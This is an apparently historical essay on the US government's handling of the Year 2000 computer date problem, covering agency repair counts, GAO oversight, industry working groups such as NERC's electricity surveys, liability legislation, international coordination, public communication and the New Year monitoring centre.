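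Agencies could also remove systems from the mission-critical list. Horn spoke of almost 8,000 such systems in March 1998, the House committee counted about 7,300 that August, and OMB counted 6,190 in May 1999. Agencies had probably retired some of the missing systems, which was a proper solution. But the House committee found that many Defense Department systems had disappeared from the database because officials had relabelled them as non-critical, a practice Yardeni had warned about.

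Between August 1998 and May 1999 the list shrank by about 1,100 systems. If none of those systems had been repaired and agencies had kept them all on the list, the share of systems counted as compliant in May would have been roughly 79 per cent instead of 93. Even in this worst case, most of the improvement was not due to relabelling. The number of compliant systems, which could not be increased by taking systems off the list, rose from about 3,650 to 5,780 over the same nine months.

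False reports could inflate the figures, however, as they had at the Defense Department in 1997. The main safeguard was that more people were checking by 1999. The lack of serious federal failures at New Year is limited evidence that the figures were accurate, because one would also expect it if unrepaired systems would have done little damage.

Yardeni was right about the temptation to relabel systems but wrong that the "mission critical approach" guaranteed failure. Agencies that remained responsible for their own repairs finished nearly all the systems on their lists. This does not prove that the Council was strong enough when he criticised it in March 1998, because the government tightened its oversight considerably over the following year.

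### GAO's recommendations

Much of that tightening followed advice from GAO. GAO told Congress in March 1998 that agencies would not repair every mission-critical system in time at their current pace. Its April report repeated the warning and found "serious vulnerabilities", according to Nextgov's *Agencies given Y2K warning* (1998). GAO welcomed the Council but wanted its chair to be stricter. It made eleven recommendations, nine on overseeing federal agencies and two on the readiness of the rest of the country.

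GAO later recorded all eleven recommendations as implemented, which was generous for some of them. Koskinen never wrote the staffing strategy GAO had asked for, although GAO accepted that other measures served the same purpose. GAO had also wanted agencies to report their progress on replacement systems, because the government often delivers new systems late. OMB asked for more information about these systems but did not require agencies to say which phase each one had reached. OMB had taken several of the recommended steps, such as asking for contingency plans for all essential work, shortly before GAO published its report on 30 April. GAO may still have prompted them, since it had already made recommendations at a hearing on 18 March.

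GAO and Koskinen disagreed mainly about priorities. GAO wanted him to decide which services mattered most across the government, based on their effects on health and safety, people's finances, national security and the economy. He refused. According to Route Fifty, he thought it was too early to make agencies narrow their efforts further. He also said agencies had already set their own priorities, GAO told Congress in June. But each agency's priorities covered only its own systems, so no agency could decide whether Medicare mattered more than air traffic control.

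In March 1999, eleven months after GAO's report, OMB did as GAO had asked and chose 42 "high-impact" programmes for their direct effect on public health, safety or well-being. The list, which soon grew to 43, included food stamps, Medicare, unemployment insurance and federal electricity generation. Each programme's lead agency had to bring together everyone involved in delivering the service, make a joint plan, and show publicly by the end of September that the programme would work.

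This changed what the government was measuring. Koskinen had explained the difference to reporters in 1998, using Social Security as his example. A full test would follow a claim from the application at a local office until the money cleared at the applicant's bank, rather than check only whether the agency could issue a payment. Engineers call this an end-to-end test, and it can expose a failure between two organisations whose own systems both work.

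States ran ten of the high-impact programmes with federal money, so federal agencies had to help repair computers they did not own. The Agriculture Department's Food and Nutrition Service, for example, hired a contractor to visit some states and advise them on testing and contingency plans.

On 14 December 1999, when 99.9 per cent of mission-critical systems were compliant, the White House listed only 30 of the 43 programmes as ready. The other 13 had missed the September target and had about two weeks left. This supports GAO's argument that counting systems was not enough. Koskinen had a reasonable point about timing, since nobody can test a whole programme until most of its parts work. But agencies could have named the programmes and brought their partners together well before March 1999.

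GAO also wanted people outside the repair teams to check the work. The government later required every agency to have a plan for independent verification and to report on it each quarter. Some agencies used their inspectors general and others hired contractors. The head of the Health Care Financing Administration said such checks had uncovered problems at the private companies that processed Medicare claims. The Department of Energy found independent reviews of its program code so useful that it recommended them for catching other kinds of error. In June 1999 OMB reported that all agencies were verifying their results, but "to varying degrees".

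The Defense Department needed these checks most. It owned about a third of the government's mission-critical systems, and the leaders of its date-change work had all left in early 1998. In August 1998, Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered his senior officials to treat the problem as a major threat to military readiness. The department later called this order the turning point. Its inspector general and the military services' auditors later issued more than 200 reports on its progress.

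The department also found a better way to decide which systems were critical, called "thin line" analysis. Staff traced the path that information followed during one of the department's main missions and listed every system along it. Managers could no longer drop an awkward system from the list by calling it non-critical if a mission depended on it. The department then tested the connected systems together in 36 operational evaluations, 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large-scale tests of linked systems, involving thousands of people and systems around the world.

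### Money and staff

Koskinen had no repair fund, so he depended on Congress to pay for work that agencies had not budgeted for. In 1998 Clinton asked for about $1 billion in the agencies' regular budgets for the following year, plus a $3.2 billion reserve for emergencies that could include the date problem. Senators proposed a separate fund of about $2.25 billion. House members argued over whether to cut other spending to pay for it. Koskinen told reporters that he did not mind which account the money came from, but that some agencies might miss their deadlines if they could not count on having it by 1 October.

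Congress passed a $3.35 billion emergency fund later that October. Agencies applied to OMB, which reviewed each request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. The chair did not control the money, but agencies could now pay to fix problems they discovered late. By early April 1999, only $626 million remained, according to figures from Nunno. The Treasury said that without the fund, and the freedom to move its own resources around, it would not have made some of its critical systems compliant.

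Programmers were also hard to find, because private companies paid more. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for federal staff, let agencies rehire retired employees for Year 2000 work without the usual cut in their pay or military pensions. Agencies could exceed the limits on overtime and other premium pay for emergency repairs where a failure threatened life or property. They could also pay groups of staff, such as programmers, up to 10 per cent extra to stay, or 25 per cent with special approval. In some cases they could exclude essential staff from early retirement schemes. The Treasury credited these incentives with largely solving the staff shortage at the Internal Revenue Service. OMB thought the shortage had mattered less than people feared, because new software tools automated part of the work.

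By December 1999 the estimated federal cost had reached $8.4 billion, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). Clinton announced that the government had finished the job "well below cost projections". The cost was well below the $30 billion that Gartner had predicted in 1996, but more than three times OMB's own first estimate.

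## Sector working groups and the law that let companies share what they found

Koskinen could sit in on an agency's management meetings, but many of the computers the public relied on belonged to companies, states and other countries. His office was to have two professionals and an assistant. According to Government Executive (1998), he said in March 1998 that federal agencies would approach the industries they already regulated or worked with. The Treasury or the Federal Reserve, for example, would deal with financial institutions, and the Department of Health and Human Services would deal with health care.

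### Twenty-five areas of concern

At an early meeting, Council members spent an afternoon listing the areas outside the federal government where computer failures would seriously harm the country. They started with electricity, telecommunications, finance and transport, and ended up with 25 areas, including drug companies, chemical plants, water treatment and local government, as Koskinen recalled in Government Executive. The Council set up working groups for these areas and put one or more federal agencies in charge of each. The lead agencies then asked each industry's trade associations to survey their members, pass on advice and report back.

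Many associations were reluctant. Koskinen remembered them objecting that "we do policy papers and lobby, but never organize operations". He also had to persuade them that federal officials had come to help and not to give orders. There was no time to write new regulations, so the Council had few other ways to reach an industry unless a regulator already had strong powers over it. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave these examples of the pairings in its final report:

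| Sector | Lead federal body | Trade association or industry group |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Department of Transportation | Air Transport Association |
| Electric power | Department of Energy | North American Electric Reliability Council |
| Financial services | Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities Industry Association |
| Natural gas | Department of Energy | American Gas Association |
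| Oil | Department of Energy | American Petroleum Institute |
| Pharmaceuticals | Department of Health and Human Services | National Pharmaceutical Alliance |
| Telecommunications | National Communications System | Network Reliability and Interoperability Council |

Responsibilities overlapped more than the table shows. Koskinen named the Federal Reserve as the coordinator for finance, and a trade magazine described the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as leading the oil and gas group.

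GAO counted more than 25 working groups, in partnership with over 250 organisations. In April 1998 it had recommended organising the work by sector, but Koskinen had described much the same plan a month earlier.

The groups took most of 1998 to get going. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion* summarises a briefing that Janet Abrams, the Council's executive director, gave that December. She said the groups had so far spent most of their time making organisations aware of the problem and were only now assessing how ready they were. The food supply group, which the Agriculture Department chaired, released its first assessment that month, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. In most sectors, the Council knew only what companies chose to tell their associations, and the summary of Abrams's briefing expresses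 suspicion that nobody was inspecting the organisations directly.

### Electric power from the first letter to the last report

About 3,200 utilities supplied electricity in the United States, and about 700 of them ran power stations. Most belonged to one of three grids that also reached into Canada and Mexico. Operators can't store electricity in large quantities, so they have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and a serious fault can spread across a whole grid. Protective relays detect faults and disconnect the affected part of the network. Operators run the system so that it can survive the loss of one, two or three facilities, but the date problem threatened to cause more failures than that at once, because every relay of a particular model might fail at the same instant.

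On 1 May 1998 Energy Secretary Federico Peña and his deputy, Elizabeth Moler, wrote to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary body that set the industry's reliability standards. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Senate Hearing 106-44* (1999) reprints the letter. Peña and Moler worried that the utilities' separate efforts were uncoordinated or incomplete. They asked NERC to organise the work and assure them in writing by 1 July 1999 that utilities had tested their critical systems. Legal authority over the grids was divided among three countries and many states and provinces, but nearly every large operator already belonged to one of NERC's ten regional councils.

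From July 1998, NERC collected a monthly spreadsheet from each of about 200 organisations that ran power stations, control centres and high-voltage lines. The organisations reported their progress on each type of equipment, whether they had a written plan and whether a senior executive was in charge. Four other associations surveyed roughly 3,000 local distributors, and the Nuclear Energy Institute covered the reactors.

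NERC promised never to link a company's name to its answers, but it published the names of the companies that had replied. Gerry Cauley, who ran NERC's Year 2000 work, said that readers could identify the others "by a process of elimination", according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Analysis* (1998). A utility could therefore admit that it was behind without public embarrassment, but people would notice if it ignored the survey. The magazine contrasted NERC's approach with a conference on oil and gas the next day, where the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission spoke for fifteen minutes and left.

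In its second report, in January 1999, NERC counted 194 of 198 large operators and 2,821 of 2,888 distributors as taking part. GAO, however, found that about 73 per cent of municipal distributors and 23 per cent of rural cooperatives had not reported their status. NERC presumably counted some distributors that had answered a request for data without saying how ready they were.

The large operators had on average finished 44 per cent of their repairs and testing by November 1998, up from 28 per cent in the previous quarter. But 46 per cent of them expected to miss the industry's target of June 1999, and 16 per cent would not finish until the last three months of the year. GAO did not check these figures, partly because it had limited access to the companies' own data.

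NERC's staff telephoned or met some of the late companies and concluded that the delays were less serious than they looked. Many involved only one to five facilities, which were waiting for a planned maintenance shutdown or for parts from a supplier. Even so, NERC decided to supervise a company's programme more closely and contact its chief executive if the company had no good reason for missing the target, skipped two monthly reports in a row, or had no written plan.

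GAO's questions changed at least one timetable. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had planned to repair five plants during maintenance shutdowns in November and December 1999. The five made up about 26 per cent of its capacity. After GAO pointed out the risk, managers worked out the cost of moving the shutdowns and brought three of them forward to June.

Nuclear plants faced stricter checks because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had legal power over them. It required every plant to report on its readiness by 1 July 1999, audited the programmes at 12 plants, and told its resident inspectors at every reactor site to review the work. By February 1999 the commission had found no date fault that affected a safety function. Most plants' protection systems were analogue and did not use dates.

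Utilities elsewhere mostly found wrong dates in logs and on displays. Some ran several generating units with almost all the clocks set two years ahead, and no live test had shut down a fully repaired unit. The newest power stations caused the most concern because they had digital controls.

The utilities' dependence on telephone companies was harder to test. Control centres often received readings from distant substations over leased telephone lines. David Swanson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represented investor-owned utilities, told senators that without those readings "we're flying blind". North America had some 3,200 electricity organisations and 1,400 telecommunications organisations, too many for all of them to test their connections together.

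NERC therefore planned a drill for 9 April 1999 in which staff would go to substations and send in the readings using backup equipment. It scheduled a fuller rehearsal of New Year's Eve for the night of 8 to 9 September. Some programmers thought both dates, the 99th day of 1999 and 9/9/99, might trigger old codes made up of nines.

On 3 August 1999 NERC announced that more than 99 per cent of critical elements in the American and Canadian systems were ready. According to NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999), utilities had found date problems in fewer than 3 per cent of their mission-critical components, and most of these would not have interrupted the supply. NERC now published the names of 251 organisations that met its standard, some with minor exceptions. But large customers still had some doubts. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Special Report* noted that at a NERC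 conference two days later, Susie Boardman of Bank of America, which had provided backup generators, said she feared that small utilities would not be ready.

### Small firms that nobody was counting

Small chemical firms had no equivalent of NERC. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that 85 million Americans lived, worked or played within five miles of 66,000 sites handling highly hazardous chemicals. In November 1998 Bennett and Christopher Dodd, the senior Democrat on the Senate special committee, asked the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which studied accidents but had no power to regulate, how exposed those sites were to Year 2000 failures.

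Gerald Poje, a board member, presented the board's findings to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works in February 1999. He said large companies with serious repair programmes were unlikely to have a catastrophe unless electricity or other utilities failed widely, but he could not say the same of small and medium-sized firms. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's 192 members made at least 90 per cent of the country's chemicals, and 100 of them had answered its survey. But many other firms stored, repackaged or used chemicals without belonging to the association, and nobody was collecting information from them. Neither the EPA nor the federal workplace safety agency had the staff to assess individual sites.

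Poje said a survey of the biggest producers was not enough, because a small firm could also be very dangerous. Days before the hearing, an accident at Concept Sciences, a Pennsylvania company with fewer than 20 employees, had killed five workers and damaged 11 other businesses. Poje cited the accident as an example but did not blame it on a date fault.

No company had told the board of a faulty chip or program that could cause a catastrophe on its own. That was encouraging, but the board did not know what several failures at once might do, and it had heard mainly from firms already looking for faults. Two large companies, Oxychem and Rohm and Haas, described their methods in detail, but Poje thought these methods unsuitable for much smaller businesses. The EPA had said it would be lenient with firms that broke environmental rules while carefully testing for date faults, but Poje did not know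 whether small firms had heard about this.

Little had changed by November 1999, when Koskinen released the government's final readiness report. Computerworld's *White House declares key infrastructure Y2K ready* (1999) reported that he expressed "high confidence" in the critical sectors, but that officials still had no solid information on small businesses or small chemical firms. The Council could identify these gaps and send out advice, but it could not tell whether the firms were ready.

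### Why companies kept quiet

Even well-organised industries had trouble sharing what they learned. Soon after Koskinen took the job, representatives of finance and telecommunications companies told him that their lawyers would not let them exchange information with competitors. The lawyers feared charges under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If several banks shared what they knew about a supplier's faulty software and then all stopped buying it, they might appear to have organised a boycott.

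Companies also feared lawsuits over mistakes. A company that told others a device was safe might have to pay damages if they relied on that and the device failed. If it wrongly called the device faulty, the manufacturer might sue. Staying silent was safer for each company, but it meant many had to test the same equipment separately.

Some organisations shared information anyway. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion praised an information-sharing effort by the computer services company EDS in a September 1998 press release. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs ran a public website showing which medical devices were affected. The site received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999.

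Koskinen told members of Congress that if they could do only one thing about the date problem, they should limit this liability. There was no time for the usual hearings and debates, so he needed unanimous consent, and a single objection could stop the bill. Trial lawyers opposed any law that limited liability. Bennett introduced the Senate version, and Koskinen recalled the House passing the bill without objection one afternoon in the summer of 1998. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act became law on 19 October.

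### What the 1998 Act protected

The Act generally protected companies from liability for statements about the date problem that they made in good faith but that turned out to be wrong. Anyone suing over a false statement had to show that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless about the truth. The Act also temporarily exempted competitors from antitrust law when they worked together to prevent or correct date failures, though they still could not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Another provision encouraged industry-wide surveys such as NERC's.

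The Act did not protect a company whose product or service failed, and contracts remained enforceable. The maker of a faulty pump controller could warn its customers with less legal risk than before, but the customers could still sue if the pump stopped.

Some evidence suggests that companies shared more after the law passed. In January 1999 NERC said the new law and the reputation of its own first report had brought more utilities into its survey. GAO, drawing on the Council's final report, described large telephone companies offering to share information with smaller ones. Leaders of the power industry also held regional conferences where local distributors discussed embedded chips, test methods and contingency plans. Harris Miller, whose trade association represented technology companies, said the Act had let businesses work together more closely.

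All of these people had wanted the Act or benefited from it, and none of them measured how much companies had shared before it passed. NERC had begun publishing the names of participants in the same months, which could also explain the rise in its numbers.

In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that companies' disclosure of their own readiness was still poor because they feared lawsuits and losing ground to competitors. Swanson told senators that month that fear of liability still had "a chilling effect" on some of the work. The Act probably did more to help engineers exchange test results than to make companies admit publicly how far behind they were.

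### The Y2K Act and its critics

Swanson's institute asked Congress for another law to discourage unnecessary lawsuits. Congress passed the Y2K Act, which became law on 20 July 1999 as Public Law 106-37. (The Senate special committee's final report gives the number as 106-31, apparently a misprint. The committee's own report of September 1999, cited on the same page, has that number.)

The Y2K Act dealt with failures as well as statements. According to IT World Canada, it required people to wait 90 days before suing and restricted class actions, in which one case covers many people with the same complaint. Dodd, who helped pass it, and his colleagues on the special committee wanted the two sides to settle problems out of court. The committee also thought the law gave suppliers another reason to check their products.

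The main objection to limiting liability is that it weakens the incentive to make repairs. For companies the Council could not reach, fear of lawsuits had been one of the few pressures to act. The objection applies more to the Y2K Act, which also helped suppliers that had neglected to repair their products, than to the 1998 Act, which mostly protected honest statements. But the Y2K Act became law little more than five months before 2000, so companies had already made many of their decisions about repairs.

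Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, later asked GAO to study how companies had used the law. He concluded from GAO's report that big companies had used the law mostly "to delay or sidetrack relief to consumers". Miller replied that Congress had meant to prevent a flood of groundless lawsuits that would have diverted resources. Although court records can support Leahy's complaint, they cannot refute Miller's claim because they omit the lawsuits that people decided not to bring.

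### The states

State governments were one of the Council's 25 areas. The Departments of Agriculture, Labor, and Health and Human Services worked with them on the ten high-impact programmes that states ran.

The Council and the National Governors' Association held meetings for the states' Year 2000 coordinators in July 1998, March 1999 and October 1999. Council staff also joined monthly conference calls with them. Koskinen hoped that, even before the meetings, the invitations would prompt governors to find out who their coordinator was or, if they had none, to appoint one quickly to avoid embarrassment. Like NERC's list of participants, the invitations put pressure on people the organiser had no power to command.

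These meetings did not guarantee that repairs would finish on time. In February 1999 the special committee reported, citing the Labor Department, that several states were behind on specific systems for federally funded programmes. The Council worried more about local government. Abrams said in her December 1998 briefing that about half of the country's county governments had no comprehensive plan.

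### Other countries

The Council's international working group, which the State Department chaired, planned to have American embassies assess the countries they were in. The department sent a survey to 260 posts and told every embassy to prepare to manage on its own for 30 days.

Reliable information was even scarcer abroad than in the United States. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained that the least prepared countries often depended on foreign investors, who might leave if a government admitted it was behind. Outside estimates also conflicted. Howard Rubin, a computer scientist, gave Germany and Russia almost the same score for progress, 0.84 and 0.83, where 1.00 meant on schedule. Gartner put Germany in the third of its four risk groups and Russia in the fourth.

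Koskinen visited the United Nations in the spring of 1998. The UN passed a resolution that June encouraging countries to cooperate, but by the summer he had decided that the UN would not take on the problem by itself. With the help of Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador, he arranged for the UN to invite its members to a meeting in New York in December. A committee of 12 Year 2000 leaders from around the world helped organise the meeting, so that it would not look like a purely American project. The World Bank offered to pay the travel costs of coordinators from poor countries, which gave those countries a reason to appoint one.

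Koskinen had hoped for about 30 countries, and far more came, though the counts differ. He later remembered 100. The Senate committee wrote "close to 100" two months after the meeting but "about 120" in its final report, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported over 120. Koskinen told Congress that probably half the delegates "weren't sure why they were there".

The delegates asked to meet again, and in June 1999 more than 170 countries sent representatives. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort by then. The invitations may have helped, but governments would have acted anyway because the deadline was approaching.

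The December meeting also led to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which was set up in February 1999. The World Bank funded it and a UN working group sponsored it, but it was not formally part of either organisation. This let its director, Bruce McConnell, deal with governments in the name of both while avoiding the delays of a more official body. Koskinen sat on its steering committee.

Like the Council, the International Y2K Cooperation Center left repairs to the people who owned the systems. It sent a bulletin about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, and it listed 45 regional conferences among its activities. It also helped prepare a network of donor countries and international agencies to assist any government overwhelmed by a failure.

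Developing and emerging economies received more than $100 million in direct aid for Year 2000 projects and $169 million in World Bank loans. These sums were small compared with the estimated $200 billion that private organisations spent worldwide. Shared information probably helped more than the money, because countries that started late could read what others had found and test only the equipment likely to fail.

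## Public progress reports, the New Year watch and the Council's closing

Koskinen wanted the people who ran computers to worry about the date problem without alarming everyone else, because a frightened public could cause the shortages it feared. He explained in Government Executive's *The Millennium Spin* (1999) that it would be a big economic problem if 100 million Americans changed one habit in the same week, for example by withdrawing cash or buying extra food. Catherine Woteki of the Agriculture Department, who co-chaired the Council's food supply group, thought panic buying was probably a bigger danger to the food supply than computer faults.

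These fears had some basis. In a Time/CNN poll, half of Americans said they planned to withdraw extra cash before the end of 1999, and a third said they would stockpile food. The Federal Reserve ordered an extra $50 billion in banknotes, equal to about a third of what was already circulating in the country.

Saying too little was also risky. Don Meyer, the spokesman for the Senate special committee, complained in mid-1999 that the government had run no public service announcements and that Clinton had not spoken about the problem on television. Officials replied that few people had been interested before 1999. Britain ran a large public warning campaign in the spring of that year. Bennett said the task was to find a balance between Paul Revere, who rode to warn of British troops in 1775, and Chicken Little, the storybook bird who thought the sky was falling. Koskinen told the documentary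 producer Retro Report that he had always worried about panic spreading, because it is hard to calm people once they are scared.

### Publishing unfinished results

Koskinen responded by persuading the sector working groups to issue public progress reports every quarter from January 1999, even when the news was bad. Some industries objected. He recalled in Government Executive that oil and gas companies feared they would alarm the public by admitting they were only 40 per cent done. He replied that people would believe the figure, because a company that wanted to lie would say it had finished, and that they would also believe the companies when they reported finishing later in the year.

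This is a good argument against crude lying, but a more careful liar would report steady, believable progress. A company that was far behind could also ignore the survey. In November 1999, Koskinen gave Congress more reasons to trust the figures, in testimony that the State Department's International Information Programs published as *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). He said that most organisations had independent reviewers checking their tests, and that government audits in industries such as electricity had found no major discrepancies. The 1998 disclosure law also kept each company's survey answers confidential, so companies had less reason to exaggerate.

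The first quarterly report, on 7 January 1999, contained few results. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that it dealt almost entirely with how the groups were organising their work. GAO asked Koskinen to include survey figures in the April report and break them down by the main parts of each sector. He said afterwards that the report gave details "to the extent possible".

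Later reports included more unwelcome numbers. In August the Council cited a survey in which 28 per cent of small businesses did not intend to do anything about the date change, according to IndustryWeek's *White House Reports Y2K Improvement, But Still Some Concerns*. A spring survey of 500 counties found that 74 per cent had a plan but only 27 per cent had finished testing, according to Government Executive's *Y2K czar says feds can't fix state, local problems* (1999).

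### The oil and gas figures

The oil and gas companies did publish their 40 per cent. The working group surveyed 2,500 companies in early 1999 and heard from about 1,000, which together supplied 88 per cent of the oil and gas that Americans used. The industry's figures over the year were as follows:

| Survey | Progress reported | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | About 40% of embedded systems in the testing phase | 94% of companies ready by 30 September |
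| June 1999 | 16% of companies with all embedded systems ready (unverified) | 94% of companies ready by 30 September |
| Final survey, published by early November 1999 | 93% of companies had finished testing their computer systems | All companies ready by 31 December |

The progress figures are not directly comparable because some count systems and others count companies. Even the 40 per cent figure is ambiguous. In the summary of its May 1999 report, GAO wrote that companies were on average 40 per cent finished testing their embedded systems. Later in the report, it wrote that 40 per cent of the systems were in the testing phase, so some might still fail.

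The June figure of 16 per cent comes from an article that someone using the name Ish posted to a mailing list. According to the article, the surveys asked companies which phase they were in, not which they had completed. The working group gave the 16 per cent only when Bennett asked for it at a meeting. This source is weak, but it agrees with GAO's more detailed description. If the article is right, the figure that the industry had been afraid to publish overstated its progress.

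The industry and GAO also emphasised different results from the January survey. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, stressed that 94 per cent of companies would be ready by the end of September, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *API*. GAO pointed out that more than a quarter would not be ready until the second half of the year. Both statements were accurate, since 72 per cent of companies expected their embedded systems to be ready by the end of June and another 22 per cent by the end of September. In July the institute publicly disputed GAO's conclusion that the industry was lagging, as Oil & Gas Journal's *API denies GAO study's claim of Y2K problems* (1999) reported. The companies had correctly expected unfinished results to attract criticism, but it came from auditors and did not cause a panic.

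Oil & Gas Journal's *US oil and gas companies Y2K-ready* (1999) reported that the final survey covered companies with 96 per cent of the country's oil and gas supply. The share that had finished testing was close to what companies had forecast for September. Nearly 150,000 petrol stations, 77 per cent of the national total, also replied. James Hoecker, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, cited the results in telling drivers they did not need to fill their tanks on New Year's Eve. After the date change, an industry adviser to the Council reported that natural gas had continued to reach more than 60 million homes and businesses, according to the Tacoma Daily Index.

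### A telephone line, a website and town meetings

Few members of the public would read an industry survey. On 7 January 1999 the Council announced a free telephone line with recorded information and live operators. The government's general information service had received 20 to 30 calls a month about the date problem in 1998, but the new line took more than 100,000 in its first three months. Stephen Smith, who managed the service for a contractor, estimated that a tenth of callers were very anxious or panicking and about half were badly misinformed. Operators told them to expect some glitches but no long, widespread breakdown. Many callers felt better after talking to someone, while others accused the operators of making excuses for the government.

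Officials expected most of the public's interest to come later in the year, but calls seem to have fallen. The line averaged 15,000 calls a month overall, according to GAO, which implies only about 10,000 a month after the first spring. The Council's website, by contrast, averaged over 45,000 hits a week and then received more than 3 million during the rollover. It included a list of rumours with replies assuring readers that pacemakers would not stop and nuclear missiles would not launch themselves.

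The government advised people to prepare as they would for a winter storm, with several days of food and water, some extra cash and a car tank more than half full. Koskinen said many thoughtful people wanted him to recommend supplies for two or three weeks. He refused because he saw no evidence that the whole country needed them. In November the Council published a checklist that recommended at least three days of food and water. Koskinen urged people to buy early, because even modest purchases could overwhelm shops if everyone made them in the last week.

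Koskinen also found that people mainly wanted to know what would happen where they lived, which a national report could not tell them. The Council therefore encouraged towns to hold "community conversations", where local utilities, banks, telephone companies and emergency managers answered questions in public. It supplied a kit that listed whom to invite and what to discuss. On a conference call with city representatives, Koskinen promised to attend any meeting they arranged within the next couple of weeks. He expected four or five invitations and attended 23 meetings.

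The meetings also put pressure on local officials, who had to explain their progress to residents. In August 1999 Koskinen said he was promoting the meetings to get those officials more involved, since the federal government could not force towns or small businesses to repair anything.

The public stayed calm. On 1 January Koskinen said that banks had needed little of the extra $50 billion and that the government would print less money that year. It is hard to say how much the Council's openness contributed to this calm. People also knew that the Federal Reserve had printed the money, and the Senate special committee gave the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, much of the credit for discouraging companies from stockpiling and investors from selling.

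### What the last report predicted

The Council released its fourth and last quarterly report on 10 November 1999. In *Remarks on Y2K Readiness and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1999) said he expected "no major national breakdowns". The figures for large organisations supported this expectation. According to Computerworld, 99.6 per cent of federally insured financial institutions had finished testing, and bulk electricity suppliers were 99 per cent ready. The largest telephone companies, which controlled about 92 per cent of the country's lines, had completed their work.

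The Council was less confident about smaller organisations. Only half of the 911 emergency dispatch systems had been repaired by October. Koskinen said callers would still get through if these systems failed, but help might arrive more slowly. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* listed small businesses, schools, hospitals and developing countries among the government's remaining worries. Koskinen thought developing countries faced the greatest risk because they had generally started late.

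He had also told Congress on 4 November that some repaired and tested systems would fail anyway. Minor failures of this kind had already occurred at a few federal agencies when the government's 2000 financial year began that autumn. He warned against judging the outcome on 1 January alone, since some faults would appear only when an organisation next sent out its bills or closed its accounts.

### The Information Coordination Center

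If something went wrong at New Year, officials would need to know quickly whether the fault was isolated or part of a pattern. Clinton had created the Information Coordination Center for this purpose on 14 June 1999 through Executive Order 13127, which amended the order that set up the Council. The new order, *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (The White House, 1999), placed the Center in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, and let Koskinen choose its director. He had already announced in April that he had chosen Peter Kind.

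The Center was to collect information, coordinate agencies' assessments of emergencies and, if necessary, help to restore systems. It did not make decisions for the agencies. About 175 to 200 people worked there, including administrators, contractors and officials on loan from across the government. Many of the officials were senior enough to act for their agencies in a crisis. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought this would have saved time if a serious crisis had occurred. The committee also noted that the government had organised the Center late and that the reporting system had problems during a December rehearsal.

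The Center ran at full strength from 28 December to 7 January. It depended on partnerships the Council had built over the previous two years. Eleven private organisations, mostly trade associations, ran reporting centres for their industries. For electricity, NERC monitored reports from the field and sent representatives to an emergency operations room at the Department of Energy. The oil and gas associations did the same. The department analysed the information from these industries and passed it to the Center.

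States reported with the help of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose ten regional offices contacted any state that had not sent a report. About 750 localities also submitted reports. The State Department supplied assessments from its embassies, and foreign governments could post their status on a website run by the International Y2K Cooperation Center.

Most domestic organisations reported twice a day through a shared computer system. They rated themselves as follows, according to GAO:

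- green if operations were normal
- yellow if an incident had reduced their capacity or service
- red if it had reduced their capacity significantly.

The system rated an organisation green unless it reported otherwise. Ratings depended on the effect of an incident, not its cause. A power company that lost lines in an ordinary storm could therefore turn yellow, while one with a dozen date faults stayed green if its customers noticed nothing. This suited the Center's main job of spotting failures that might need a national response, but it was a poor way to count date faults.

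Staff also followed news reports and checked the ones that seemed important. When a website reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, the Food and Drug Administration investigated and found the story false. On 31 December the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia had to deny early reports from Washington that a date fault had shut down one of its units (Nextgov, *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud*, 1999). The federal weather and oceans agency, NOAA, lent staff to a public information centre that answered questions on the Council's behalf (NOAA, 2000). Koskinen held more than ten press conferences over the New Year and leap-day periods.

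It also helped that New Year's Day fell on a Saturday, so many organisations could test their systems before reopening. At a Department of Energy site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, staff testing a system that tracked nuclear material found that it could not transfer its files, because one part had begun to produce four-digit years while another still expected two. They moved the data on magnetic tape until they fixed the fault. GAO considered this kind of weekend testing a key reason date errors had so little effect on services.

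### What failed in the United States

The most serious known federal failure began at 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when a Defense Department ground station could no longer process information from an intelligence satellite. The satellite itself kept working. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the station had processed nothing for two to three hours, according to UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000). Backup procedures then covered the department's most urgent needs, and the station returned to full operation on 3 January.

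It is uncertain how much intelligence the Department of Defense lost. The Chicago Tribune reported a possible "vast loss", but at the department's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), its spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, called the story wrong and said the subject had become a test of credibility between the Pentagon and the press. Outsiders could do little to check either account, because the department sent its status reports to the Center over a classified line. The department was more open about its small failures. In a briefing transcript posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2000), an official mentions a cash register in Okinawa that would not process receipts.

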